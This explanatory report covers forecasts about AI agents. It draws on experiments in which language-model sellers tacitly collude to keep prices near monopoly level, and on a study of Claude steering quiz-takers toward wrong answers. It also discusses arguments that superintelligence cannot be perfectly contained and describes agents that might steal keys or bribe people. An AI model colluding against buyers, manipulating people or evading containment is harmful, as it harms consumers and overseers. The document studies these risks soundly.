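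Lee tested four inexpensive language models in markets with four sellers, running each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. A seller who cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 could raise its profit for that round from 0.20 to 0.34. Despite this incentive, markets with only Claude sellers captured 79 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would make. Gemini sellers captured 72 per cent and DeepSeek sellers 24 per cent. GPT sellers captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

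Raising prices and profiting from them were different skills. In mixed markets, Gemini did the most to raise prices, but Claude and DeepSeek charged a few cents less and earned more.

The way a company sets up a model can matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler and colleagues compared two setups in the same market. Buyers kept only 15 per cent of the total gains when the sellers saw each other's past prices and chose a new price every round. They kept 95 per cent when the sellers saw summaries of their own results and revised their plans every 25 or 50 rounds. Conventional learning algorithms were easier to forecast, but slow. After ten million rounds, 20 of 21 pairings of six such algorithms had reached competitive prices. A seventh algorithm kept prices close to the maximum when it played against itself.

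Struski and colleagues point out that a price above the competitive level may reflect poor trading rather than collusion, since their traders often failed to find the competitive price at all. Lee's GPT markets fit that explanation, because prices there rose above the monopoly level, which hurt every seller. Poor trading can't explain every result, though, because Bichler's sellers did reach competitive prices when they had different information. Errors can also run consistently in one direction. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026) found that language-model sellers in simulated energy auctions pushed prices further and further above the equilibrium.

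### Prices that people can't interpret

The economist Markus Brunnermeier thinks AI traders could cause a deeper problem. His paper for the August 2026 Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers, *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier 2026), describes "asymmetric understanding", in which AI systems can predict how people will respond but people systematically misread the AI systems. The example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert commentators took it for a mistake and saw its value only later.

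People can learn from a price if they know how traders turn news into orders. When long-term interest rates rise, for example, a central bank wants to know whether investors expect more inflation or want a higher reward for risk, because the two may call for different responses. If AI systems set the price by rules that nobody can interpret, the bank can't infer the reason from the price. Human traders who don't understand why a price fell will also be less willing to buy, which could make the fall worse.

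Brunnermeier expects central banks to lose a strategic advantage too. AI traders can study every speech and decision a central bank has made, while the bank learns much less about them. They might borrow so heavily that the bank couldn't raise interest rates without causing a crisis. Detailed rules would give AI traders more to exploit, so Brunnermeier suggests simple, strict rules, genuinely random decisions within announced limits, and separate markets where people can trade without AI. He presents all this as a bad scenario worth preparing for, and expects the benefits of AI to be larger than the harms.

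Much of this is compatible with the earlier results. A shopper's budget and the cost of shipping coffee limit what can happen whether or not anyone understands the traders. But Brunnermeier goes too far in writing that the efficient-market hypothesis "loses its epistemic foundation". An investor can use a price as an estimate without knowing how traders arrived at it, just as people use weather forecasts. If the traders become more capable, the investor is even less able to predict the price's errors. Brunnermeier's argument is much stronger for a central bank, which needs to know why a price changed as well as by how much.

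Forecasters may also be able to predict an AI trader without understanding its internal workings. Bichler and colleagues wrote a simple rule that favours recently profitable prices and rarely tries higher ones. It reproduced a language model's final prices with an average error of 0.02, in a market where the competitive price was at most 0.126 and the maximum was 0.36, but it described only one of their two setups. This supports Brunnermeier's point that the Lucas critique is harder to deal with when traders are AI systems, because a new prompt or a different view of the market can change their behaviour and nobody can read their stable goals from the network.

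One of Brunnermeier's remedies for collusion is to require a variety of AI systems. Lee's experiment tested this idea fairly directly. Mixed markets were no less collusive on average than single-model markets, and adding Gemini made them more collusive. Only the market with one seller from each of the four companies was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

Nobody has tested the claim about central banks. Random decisions can protect a weaker player who knows all the options and faces an opponent with entirely opposed interests, as in the row-and-column game. But a central bank can't list everything traders might do, and most of the time it wants them to understand its plans. Random decisions that frustrate a hostile trader would also make it harder for families to plan their mortgage payments.

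## Wages when machines can do the same work

A wage is a price, and a forecaster can work out an upper limit for it in much the same way as for the gap in coffee prices between two ports. If a machine can do a job, no employer will pay a person more for it than the machine would cost. The forecaster needs to know the machine's cost and how much work it replaces, but not how it does the work.

### Gaining from trade and going hungry

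Economists who expect people to keep their jobs often appeal to comparative advantage, an idea from the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. Suppose a person can make one unit of X or one of Y in an hour, and a machine can make 100 of X or 10 of Y. The machine is better at both, but it could make 10 X in the time it takes to make one Y, while the person could make only one. If the person sells a Y to the machine's owner for five X, the person earns five X in an hour instead of one, and the owner gives up five X for the Y instead of 10.

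The owner gains from buying Y because machine hours are scarce, and using them for Y leaves fewer for X. An owner who could add machine hours at no cost would have no reason to buy Y from anyone.

Now suppose anyone can rent as many machine hours as they like for 2 dollars each. A machine hour replaces ten human hours of making Y, so no employer will pay a person more than 2 ÷ 10 = 0.20 dollars an hour for that job. For X, the limit is 0.02 dollars. The person still does best by making Y, but earns only 2 dollars in a ten-hour day.

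Whether anyone can live on that wage depends on prices. Machine-made X would cost 0.02 dollars each, so an hour's pay buys ten of them, far more than the person could make alone. But if a day's food costs 5 dollars because growing it takes land that other people want, the wage is below subsistence. Working alone wouldn't help someone who would have to rent the same land.

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) argues that wages could fall below what people need to live on once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of work people do. Comparative advantage shows that people and AI both gain from trade, but not that people will earn enough to eat. Even the optimistic essay *AGI will not make labor worthless* accepts this.

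### Minds that anyone can copy

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson imagined that engineers learn to run a copy of a human brain on a computer before they can build human-level AI any other way. The copies would multiply quickly, and Hanson forecast that wages would fall while total wealth rose.

Hanson later told Gizmodo that the wage would fall to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training a mind for the job divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive minds to compete for the job. If hardware costs $1 an hour, and training costs $1 million shared among 1,000 copies that each work for 10,000 hours, training adds only $0.10 an hour.

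This forecast depends on competition, regardless of what the minds think. In a passage that Econlib reprints, Hanson limits it to "competitively supplied" minds. A company that owned the only copy of a brilliant lawyer could limit further copying and charge much more.

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* also models the whole economy. While computers are expensive, they do few jobs and make the remaining jobs more valuable, so wages rise. Once they are cheap enough to replace people, the wage can't stay above the cost of a computer that does the same work. In one example, computer prices halve every two years and wages fall just as fast, while output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

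The forecast changes if people want some services only from other people, perhaps because a human servant brings status. If pay for such services always makes up 5 per cent of output, wages grow with the economy, which doubles every 27 months. Labour's share in the example starts at 25 per cent, so a sudden drop to 5 per cent would cut wages by four fifths. At that growth rate, wages would take between five and six years to recover.

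### A race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) breaks work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing each needs. Machines gradually become able to do harder tasks. The economy needs all the tasks together, so having plenty of one makes the others more valuable.

In this model, people earn more than the machines that could replace them as long as

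capital ÷ labour > automated share ÷ (1 − automated share).

The automated share is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. In those tasks, one unit of capital does as much work as one unit of labour. If the automated share is 80 per cent, labour stays scarce only if there are more than 4 units of capital for each unit of labour. This threshold rises to 9 units at 90 per cent and 99 units at 99 per cent. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation.

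Automation raises wages at first and lowers them later. In an example with ten units of capital per unit of labour, wages rise until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent before machines can do 91 per cent. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would miss the fall.

Korinek and Suh simulated several possible futures:

| What machines can do | What happens to wages |
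|---|---|
| 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2 per cent a year |
| Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Many tasks soon, but never all | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |
| 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, with an input nobody can make more of | Peak after about 10 years, then decline |

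In Korinek and Suh's model, the economy grows by 18 per cent a year after full automation, but wages stay flat. With the model's starting values, that flat level is about 64 per cent below where wages began.

Whether wages keep rising depends mainly on whether there is a limit to how complex human work can be. If there is, machines eventually reach it and wages can collapse, though automated research might then raise productivity enough to lift them again. If some tasks always remain beyond machines, wages can keep rising, provided that automation is slow enough and no essential input is fixed. A society could also reserve jobs such as judge and priest for people, but if it held back automation enough to maximise wage growth, it would eventually forgo nearly all the output it could have had.

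### Paying for the computing a worker saves

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computers can do any job with enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if keeping the amount of it fixed would either eventually stop economic growth or make the work's price rise without limit. Energy production is a likely example. Other work is supplementary, perhaps including hospitality and customer support.

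Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. This is consistent with Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which doesn't require both sides to specialise. Suppose X and Y are both bottlenecks, and at first machines make only X while people make only Y. As machines multiply, the supply of X grows while the supply of Y stays the same, so Y becomes more valuable until it pays to move some machines to Y. The cost of machine-made Y then sets the price of human-made Y.

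Once machines can do the same work, a person doing bottleneck work earns the value of the computing power that their work saves. A person doing supplementary work that hasn't been automated earns less than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, since otherwise it would be cheaper to automate the job. Wages stop growing while output keeps rising, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

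Computers could take a long time to match the combined computing power of human brains. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and one human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains perform about 80,000 times as many operations as the computers. The computers' total power would have to double about 16 times to catch up. But nobody knows whether replacing a worker takes as much computing power as a brain uses, so this is only a rough guide.

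Wages level off in Restrepo's model but keep falling in Hanson's, largely because Hanson assumes that doubling every input less than doubles output. They also disagree about human service. Restrepo doubts that parents would refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child because it lacked a human touch, and expects enough computing power to make up for most such preferences. The status of being served by a person is harder to replace this way, because a better machine still isn't a person. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, discusses this "relational sector" as a candidate for what will stay scarce.

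### Could workers as a group lose?

Restrepo argues that total wages can't fall below their pre-AGI level. Some workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before. If they produced more there than they add to the wider economy, the economy wouldn't be using them efficiently, and competition should correct that. Individual workers may still lose a lot, especially if their skills used to be rare.

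The proof requires human skill and computing power to be the only scarce inputs. A zone that also needs land and energy would have to outbid the machine economy for them. Restrepo thinks any resulting loss would be limited because AGI would help expand the supply of both.

Barnett thinks the shortage of land and energy will eventually determine what happens to wages. In Barnett's model, if a tenth of income goes to landowners and the amount of land is fixed, doubling both labour and capital multiplies output by 2^0.9, or about 1.87, so output per worker and the wage fall by about 7 per cent. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, cut the wage in half. Better technology could cancel that loss by doubling productivity over the same period.

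Barnett expects technological progress to offset the downward pressure on wages for many years, but not for ever. Even 1 per cent annual productivity growth would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Barnett guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within a century. The long-run argument is stronger than the 20-year estimate, because a fall that soon would also require machines to multiply much faster than factories and roads, with too little innovation to compensate.

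Living standards can't be predicted from wages alone, however, because people whose work earns almost nothing could live well on dividends or government payments.

### Horses and bank tellers

Horses are the usual example of workers that machines replaced. Hanson notes that carriages made horses more useful before cars replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. A horse's wage is in effect its feed and care, and once a tractor could do the work for less, farmers stopped breeding horses for it. Comparative advantage did not prevent this decline. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep some horses, mostly for entertainment.

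Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own the machines that do their work, learn new trades and pay each other for services. But only people who own machines benefit from owning them, and learning a new trade helps only until machines can do that too.

Bank tellers fared better when cash machines arrived. The economist James Bessen found that the average urban branch in the United States went from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened 43 per cent more of them. Together, these changes imply that the number of tellers in urban branches fell by about 7 per cent, instead of 35 per cent. Cash machines took over one task and left tellers with others, such as selling loans. After 2010, as customers moved to online and mobile banking, the number of tellers fell by more than a third.

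### The labour market in late 2026

Call centres show one of the clearest declines in employment so far. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put worldwide headcount 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year over year in each of the latest eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or shrank while the other work kept growing. A general slump can't explain that difference, but the timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused it. Only 10.8 per cent of the call-centre workers who moved to other jobs in those countries reached the better-paid technical and customer roles that were still growing.

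According to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the Philippine outsourcing industry was still expanding, and it employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. The industry includes much more than call centres, and one country can gain jobs while the world total falls.

Layoff counts are harder to interpret. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The bank's model put the net loss in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June, and the layoff count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that companies don't refill. Challenger, Gray & Christmas's separate count of AI-related cuts fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October. A month with few such layoffs may mean little, since Goldman found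 that companies have usually saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

Goldman also estimated that construction employment linked to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. This fits the early stage of Hanson's model, in which machines raise the demand for work they can't do. But those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and they would go to machines if robots learned to build data centres.

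This evidence doesn't test forecasts about machines that do every task better. Tellers, call-centre workers and builders could all move to work that machines couldn't do, and Hanson's model and Korinek and Suh's both allow wages to rise while such work remains. Strong employment in 2026 therefore doesn't refute their forecasts of a later fall in wages, nor do shrinking call centres confirm them. Most of these figures also count jobs, while the models forecast wages.

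### A measurement that could settle it

Economists on both sides largely agree that full automation would greatly raise output and shrink labour's share of it, and that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. They disagree about how far scarce land and energy would hold wages down, and about how much people would pay to be served by humans.

A useful measurement would start with a job that machines can already do entirely. The highest wage an employer would pay a person to do it is the cost of a machine hour divided by the number of human hours it replaces. An economist could then calculate how many hours of work at that wage would buy a month's food, housing and energy, and track that number as machines multiply. A falling or steady number would support Restrepo's view of scarce inputs, while one that keeps rising because rent and energy take more of each hour's pay would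 support Barnett's.

Estimating the demand for human service requires separate data on the share of income people spend on it as they grow richer. If that share stays at 5 per cent, the wages Hanson describes rise with the economy. If it halves every time output per person doubles, those wages don't rise at all.

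## Physical and computational limits that bind any agent

The cost of a machine hour limits what an employer will pay a person for the same work, and physics limits how cheap a machine hour can become. Physical limits don't depend on an agent's goals or ability. But people call things impossible for different reasons, and a more capable agent could do some of those things.

| Kind of limit | Example | What would remove it |
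|---|---|---|
| Physical law | No signal travels faster than light | Evidence that the law is wrong |
| Mathematical theorem | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop | Nothing, where the theorem's assumptions hold |
| Unproved conjecture | No fast method solves every giant sudoku | Somebody finding such a method |
| Present engineering | Current chips do about 14 trillion small calculations per joule | Better chips |

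Only physical laws and theorems bind an agent of any ability, and a forecaster can still apply them to the wrong question. London is about 5,570 kilometres from New York along the Earth's surface, so light takes about 19 milliseconds to cover the distance, or about 28 in glass fibre, where it travels a third slower. No trader in London can react to news from New York in under 19 milliseconds unless the signal takes a shorter route. Neutrinos, which pass through rock, could save about half a millisecond by going straight through the Earth. An agent with a copy in each city can also carry out a prearranged plan in both at the same moment, because the delay applies only to new information.

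### How much room chips have left

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

By a rule of thumb in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), a calculation with 4-bit numbers loses roughly 4 to 8 bits, so Landauer's limit requires it to use at least 1 to 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. NVIDIA lists a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin chips at 1.4 × 10²¹ such calculations a second. That is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per calculation, three to six million times the limit.

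Today's type of chip will probably stop improving long before it reaches Landauer's minimum. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) adds up the energy such a chip can't avoid using. Holding a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum, each 4-bit calculation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors, and charging the wires between them also takes energy. The paper's central estimate of the ceiling is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ calculations per joule, about 340 times the figure for NVIDIA's site, though the true ceiling could easily be five times higher or lower. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules, so a chip at the central estimate could do at most 1.7 × 10²³ calculations for a dollar's worth of electricity. That sets a minimum price for machine work, however cheap the chips themselves become.

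Another design might avoid both that ceiling and the obstacle described in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025), which reports an experiment that counted single electrons in silicon memory cells. Erasing a bit dissipated more energy than Landauer's minimum, even with effectively unlimited time, because the cells couldn't start from thermal equilibrium.

Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing bits. Lloyd recounts in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that John von Neumann wrongly guessed in the 1950s that every logical step must dissipate kT ln 2 of energy. Flipping a bit loses no information, because flipping it again restores it. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps like this, so in principle it need not give off heat. In practice a computer makes errors, and clearing them means erasing bits,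 which does give off heat.

Energy also limits computing speed. Under quantum mechanics, a computer with average energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary steps a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applies this to one kilogram of matter, counting all the energy in its mass (E = mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules), and gets 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ steps a second. Hans Bremermann had earlier proposed a similar limit of about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram, but critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty principle in deriving it.

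A machine at Lloyd's limit would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one step in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10⁴⁰ steps a second. One Rubin chip does 3.5 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit calculations a second. If each of those counts as a thousand elementary steps, the limit for a kilogram of ordinary matter is still about 3 × 10²⁰ times the chip's speed.

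Lloyd's limit is too high to help forecast the next decade's computers, but it permanently rules out some methods. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at that limit for the age of the universe, would perform about 10⁹³ steps. Go has more than 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so no agent will ever play it by listing them all. Programs have still beaten human champions, because playing well doesn't require listing every position.

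### Twelve bounces

Some predictions fail no matter how much computing power an agent has. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball bouncing without friction between three disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gaps L between them are 5 centimetres.

Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance apart. They hit the curved surface at slightly different angles, and the bounce doubles the difference. By the time they have crossed the gap, the distance between them has grown by a factor of at least

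2L/R = 2 × 5 / 2 = 5.

Any error in measuring the ball's position grows fivefold with each bounce, so after 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes 2.4 centimetres, which is more than the radius of a disk. Nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Measuring the ball's position more finely than the width of an atom wouldn't help, because the uncertainty principle would make its speed less certain.

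A player who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict its path for only four bounces. A measurement a million times more precise would extend that to only twelve.

An agent can sometimes plan a consistently good strategy for something it can't predict, although Heninger concludes that it can't. A casino can't predict a single spin of its roulette wheel, but it makes money every year. AI Impacts, which published Heninger's essay, acknowledges elsewhere that the statistics of a chaotic motion are often predictable even when the motion itself isn't.

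An agent can also steer a system that it can't predict far ahead. If a player could nudge the ball after every bounce, a tenth of a millimetre of error would grow to only half a millimetre before the next correction. Chaos helps an agent that can intervene, since small pushes have large effects. In the 1980s NASA used this sensitivity to send an old spacecraft to a comet with very little fuel. Alternatively, the agent can avoid the chaos, as Heninger says good pinball players do. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that returns it to them.

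*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also objects that the argument from chaos would imply that humans can't be much more capable than other animals. Humans live with chaotic weather too, but they can build roofs to protect themselves from it.

Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day weather forecasts at about two weeks. Forecasts have been gaining roughly a day of useful range per decade. In 2024, Google DeepMind's GenCast beat the leading physics-based system on 97 per cent of measures, with forecasts up to 15 days ahead. The European centre that runs that system has used its own AI model alongside it since February 2025.

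The two-week limit is an estimate and may be too low. In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of an AI weather model until its output matched the weather that followed, and its forecasts then kept some skill beyond 30 days. Forecasters can't make that adjustment in advance, because it uses the weather they are trying to predict. AI models may also understate how fast tiny errors grow, so the result is weak evidence that anyone will ever forecast rain a month ahead.

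### Programs that nobody can check

No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved this in 1936, and the task is known as the halting problem. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker returns "stops", and stops if it returns "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about this program either way.

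Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, extended the halting-problem proof to safety. Adding a harmful action to the end of any program creates a new program that does harm exactly when the original one stops, so a checker that could always detect harm would also solve the halting problem. They assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program, and conclude that no algorithm can contain it perfectly.

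*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accepts the theorem but disputes its implications. Like Rice's theorem, it doesn't stop engineers from checking particular programs, which they can write to be easy to check. They could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued against this kind of objection, saying that a machine meant to tackle epidemics or poverty takes the state of the whole world as input, and that formal checking works only for narrow classes of programs and inputs. That is a serious practical difficulty, but they haven't proved it insurmountable. They also accept that approximate checks remain possible, with an error rate that can be made small but never zero.

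Their definition of containment also requires the guard to stop every harmful program and let every harmless one run. A guard that blocks whatever it can't prove harmless fails the second condition, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. It would block some useful programs, and how many depends on how well people can design programs that can be proved harmless. They would also have to define harm precisely, which Alfonseca and colleagues assume somebody has done.

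The theorem also applies to the superintelligence. An AI that wanted to build a better successor without changing its own goals would have no method for checking every possible design, so it would have to stick to designs it could understand.

Some individual questions of this kind are also out of reach. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any program with n internal states can run on a simple computer before it stops. In 2024, mathematicians proved that BB(5) is 47,176,870. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, recalls proving with Adam Yedidia a decade earlier that the standard axioms of set theory can't determine BB(8000). By October 2026, a series of AI-assisted improvements had lowered that to BB(230). If those axioms are consistent, no agent can derive BB(230) from them, and nobody knows at which n between 5 and 230 this limit begins.

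### Hard in the worst case

A computer can quickly check a completed sudoku, even a giant one, but filling it in may take far longer. Computer scientists call a method quick if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n³. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. In early December 2026, it was still unknown whether the two classes are the same. Most experts think they differ, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts the probability of that at 96 per cent.

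If P and NP differ, no agent has a quick method that solves every giant sudoku, but an agent might still solve nearly all the ones it encounters. In a standard NP problem called 3-SAT, the task is to find values for yes-or-no variables that satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition involves three variables. Among randomly generated lists, the hard ones cluster around 4.3 conditions per variable, and those with far fewer are usually easy. Finding the shortest tour of many points is also hard in the worst case, but by 2006 researchers had found a tour of 85,900 points from a chip-design problem and proved it was the shortest.

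An agent can often settle for a good solution instead of the best one, but even a good solution can be hard to find in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that for certain systems of equations, finding values that satisfy 1 per cent of the equations is as hard as any problem in NP, even when some set of values satisfies 99 per cent of them.

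Encryption needs problems that are hard in the typical case, because a cipher that is hard to break only for a few rare keys is useless. A proof that P and NP differ wouldn't show that such problems exist.

### What the proofs of 2026 changed

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved a related statement, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. If a grid has a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. Larger grids have similar formulas with more terms. A computer can find the determinant of a large grid quickly because the minus signs allow many terms to cancel.

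By Anthropic's proof, any method that finds the permanent of an n-by-n grid using only addition and multiplication needs at least about

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

steps, where c is a constant. This grows faster than any fixed power of n, so no agent will ever find a quick method of that type. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the true cost may be far higher.

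The theorem rules out very little about grids that anyone could write down. If c were 1 and the logarithm were base 2, the bound would exceed n³ only for grids with more than 134 million rows, and n¹⁰ only for grids with more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows. It also doesn't rule out other types of method. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow explains that ordinary computers may be much more powerful than computers that can only add and multiply, and that P versus NP remains "far out of reach for man or machine".

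A month earlier, AI had overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that many other limits relied on. The conjecture held that every method for solving 3-SAT needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI announced a faster method on 26 October, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another the next day. Anyone who had predicted that a more capable agent could not find such a method would have been wrong.

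But they would have lost nothing in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far too many to fit in any computer's memory. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P and NP differ from 97 to 95 per cent after the hypothesis fell, then raised it to 96 after the proof of VP ≠ VNP.

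A third result came closer to systems in use. Some newer encryption depends on the difficulty of finding short distances in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers chose it because they expected it to resist quantum computers. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time on certain structured lattices. Quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem size n, but far more slowly than an exponential. For example, when n is 1,024, n^(log₂ n) is 2¹⁰⁰ and 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴.

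The Cryptography Incident Review Group, in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), found that the attack doesn't break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but expected the attack to improve. The US standards agency said on 3 December that it remained confident in both standards. A forecast that no agent will read a message encrypted this way has good support for now, but it rests on a conjecture that has recently become weaker. The forecast also assumes that the agent will attack the mathematics, but the agent might instead steal the key or bribe someone who has it.

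### Are there ceilings near human ability?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that some tasks contain so much unavoidable error that trained people are already close to the best possible performance. They predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

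Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that forecasting ability has a ceiling near the human level has held so far, but only barely. By summer 2026, the best bots had matched professional forecasters, after trailing them badly a year earlier. The tie could mean that the bots have reached a ceiling, or that they are still improving and happen to be passing the human level. If they pull clearly ahead on geopolitical questions over the next few seasons, the ceiling is higher than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

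A quicker test is to average the forecasts of the best people and the best bots. If the average beats both, neither group has reached the ceiling, because each group's forecasts contain information that the other's lack. The ceiling also depends on what the forecaster can observe. An agent that runs its own polls can predict an election better than one that only reads the newspapers, even if the two reason equally well.

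The prediction about persuasion has been less accurate. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct quiz answers while a persuader tried to steer them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet steered them more successfully than humans who were paid to persuade, towards both right and wrong answers, and the wrong answers cost the quiz takers money.

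People may resist persuasion better when they could lose a job or life savings rather than a small bonus. But a limit on how much an AI can persuade someone in one conversation wouldn't limit its total effect, because an AI no more persuasive than a good salesperson could still talk to a million customers at once.

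## What competition and training select for

Physical limits apply to every agent, but they allow a huge range of agents. Selection, the process in which some variants leave more copies or last longer because of their traits, narrows that range. A forecaster who knows which traits help can predict which kinds of agent will remain, whatever any of them wants.

The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, infects an ant and makes it climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing cow is likely to eat it. Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) uses the fluke as an example of ruthless behaviour without intention. Flukes that made their ants climb reached more cattle and left more offspring.

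The biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes, so the same reasoning can apply to companies, ideas and software.

### Counting copies

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how selection changes a trait. The change in the trait's average has two parts. One is the covariance between the trait and the number of copies each individual leaves, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The other is the average change that occurs during copying, counting each individual once for every copy. Both are divided by the average number of copies:

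Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄.

Here z is an individual's trait value, w is the number of copies it leaves, and Δz is how much its copies' trait values differ from its own on average. E and a bar both mean an average over individuals.

Suppose 10 per cent of AI systems have a trait (z = 1) and the rest don't (z = 0). Each system with the trait leaves 1.5 copies and each of the others leaves one. The average is 1.05 copies, and the covariance between z and the number of copies is 0.15 − 1.05 × 0.1 = 0.045. If copying is perfect, the trait's share rises by 0.045 ÷ 1.05, or about 4.3 points, to 14.3 per cent. The ratio of systems with the trait to those without it starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.5 each round. After ten rounds it is 1.5¹⁰ ÷ 9, or about 6.4 to 1, and the trait's share is about 86.5 per cent.

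The second part of the equation matters when copying is unreliable. If one in ten copies loses the trait, its share levels off at 70 per cent. If one in three loses it, the trait doesn't spread, because 1.5 × 2/3 = 1.

The equation holds for any population by definition, so no evidence could refute it. It yields a forecast only when the forecaster can estimate the numbers of copies in advance, rather than inferring afterwards that the survivors must have been fit because they survived.

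### Firms that survive

Economists often assume that firms maximise profit, although managers rarely know which decision would do that. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian argued that economists could make useful predictions anyway. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where travellers will still be driving later. If the petrol stations were on a different road, the travellers who got far would be on that one, though nobody had reasoned any better. Similarly, the firms that survive competition are those that make money, whether through skill, imitation or luck.

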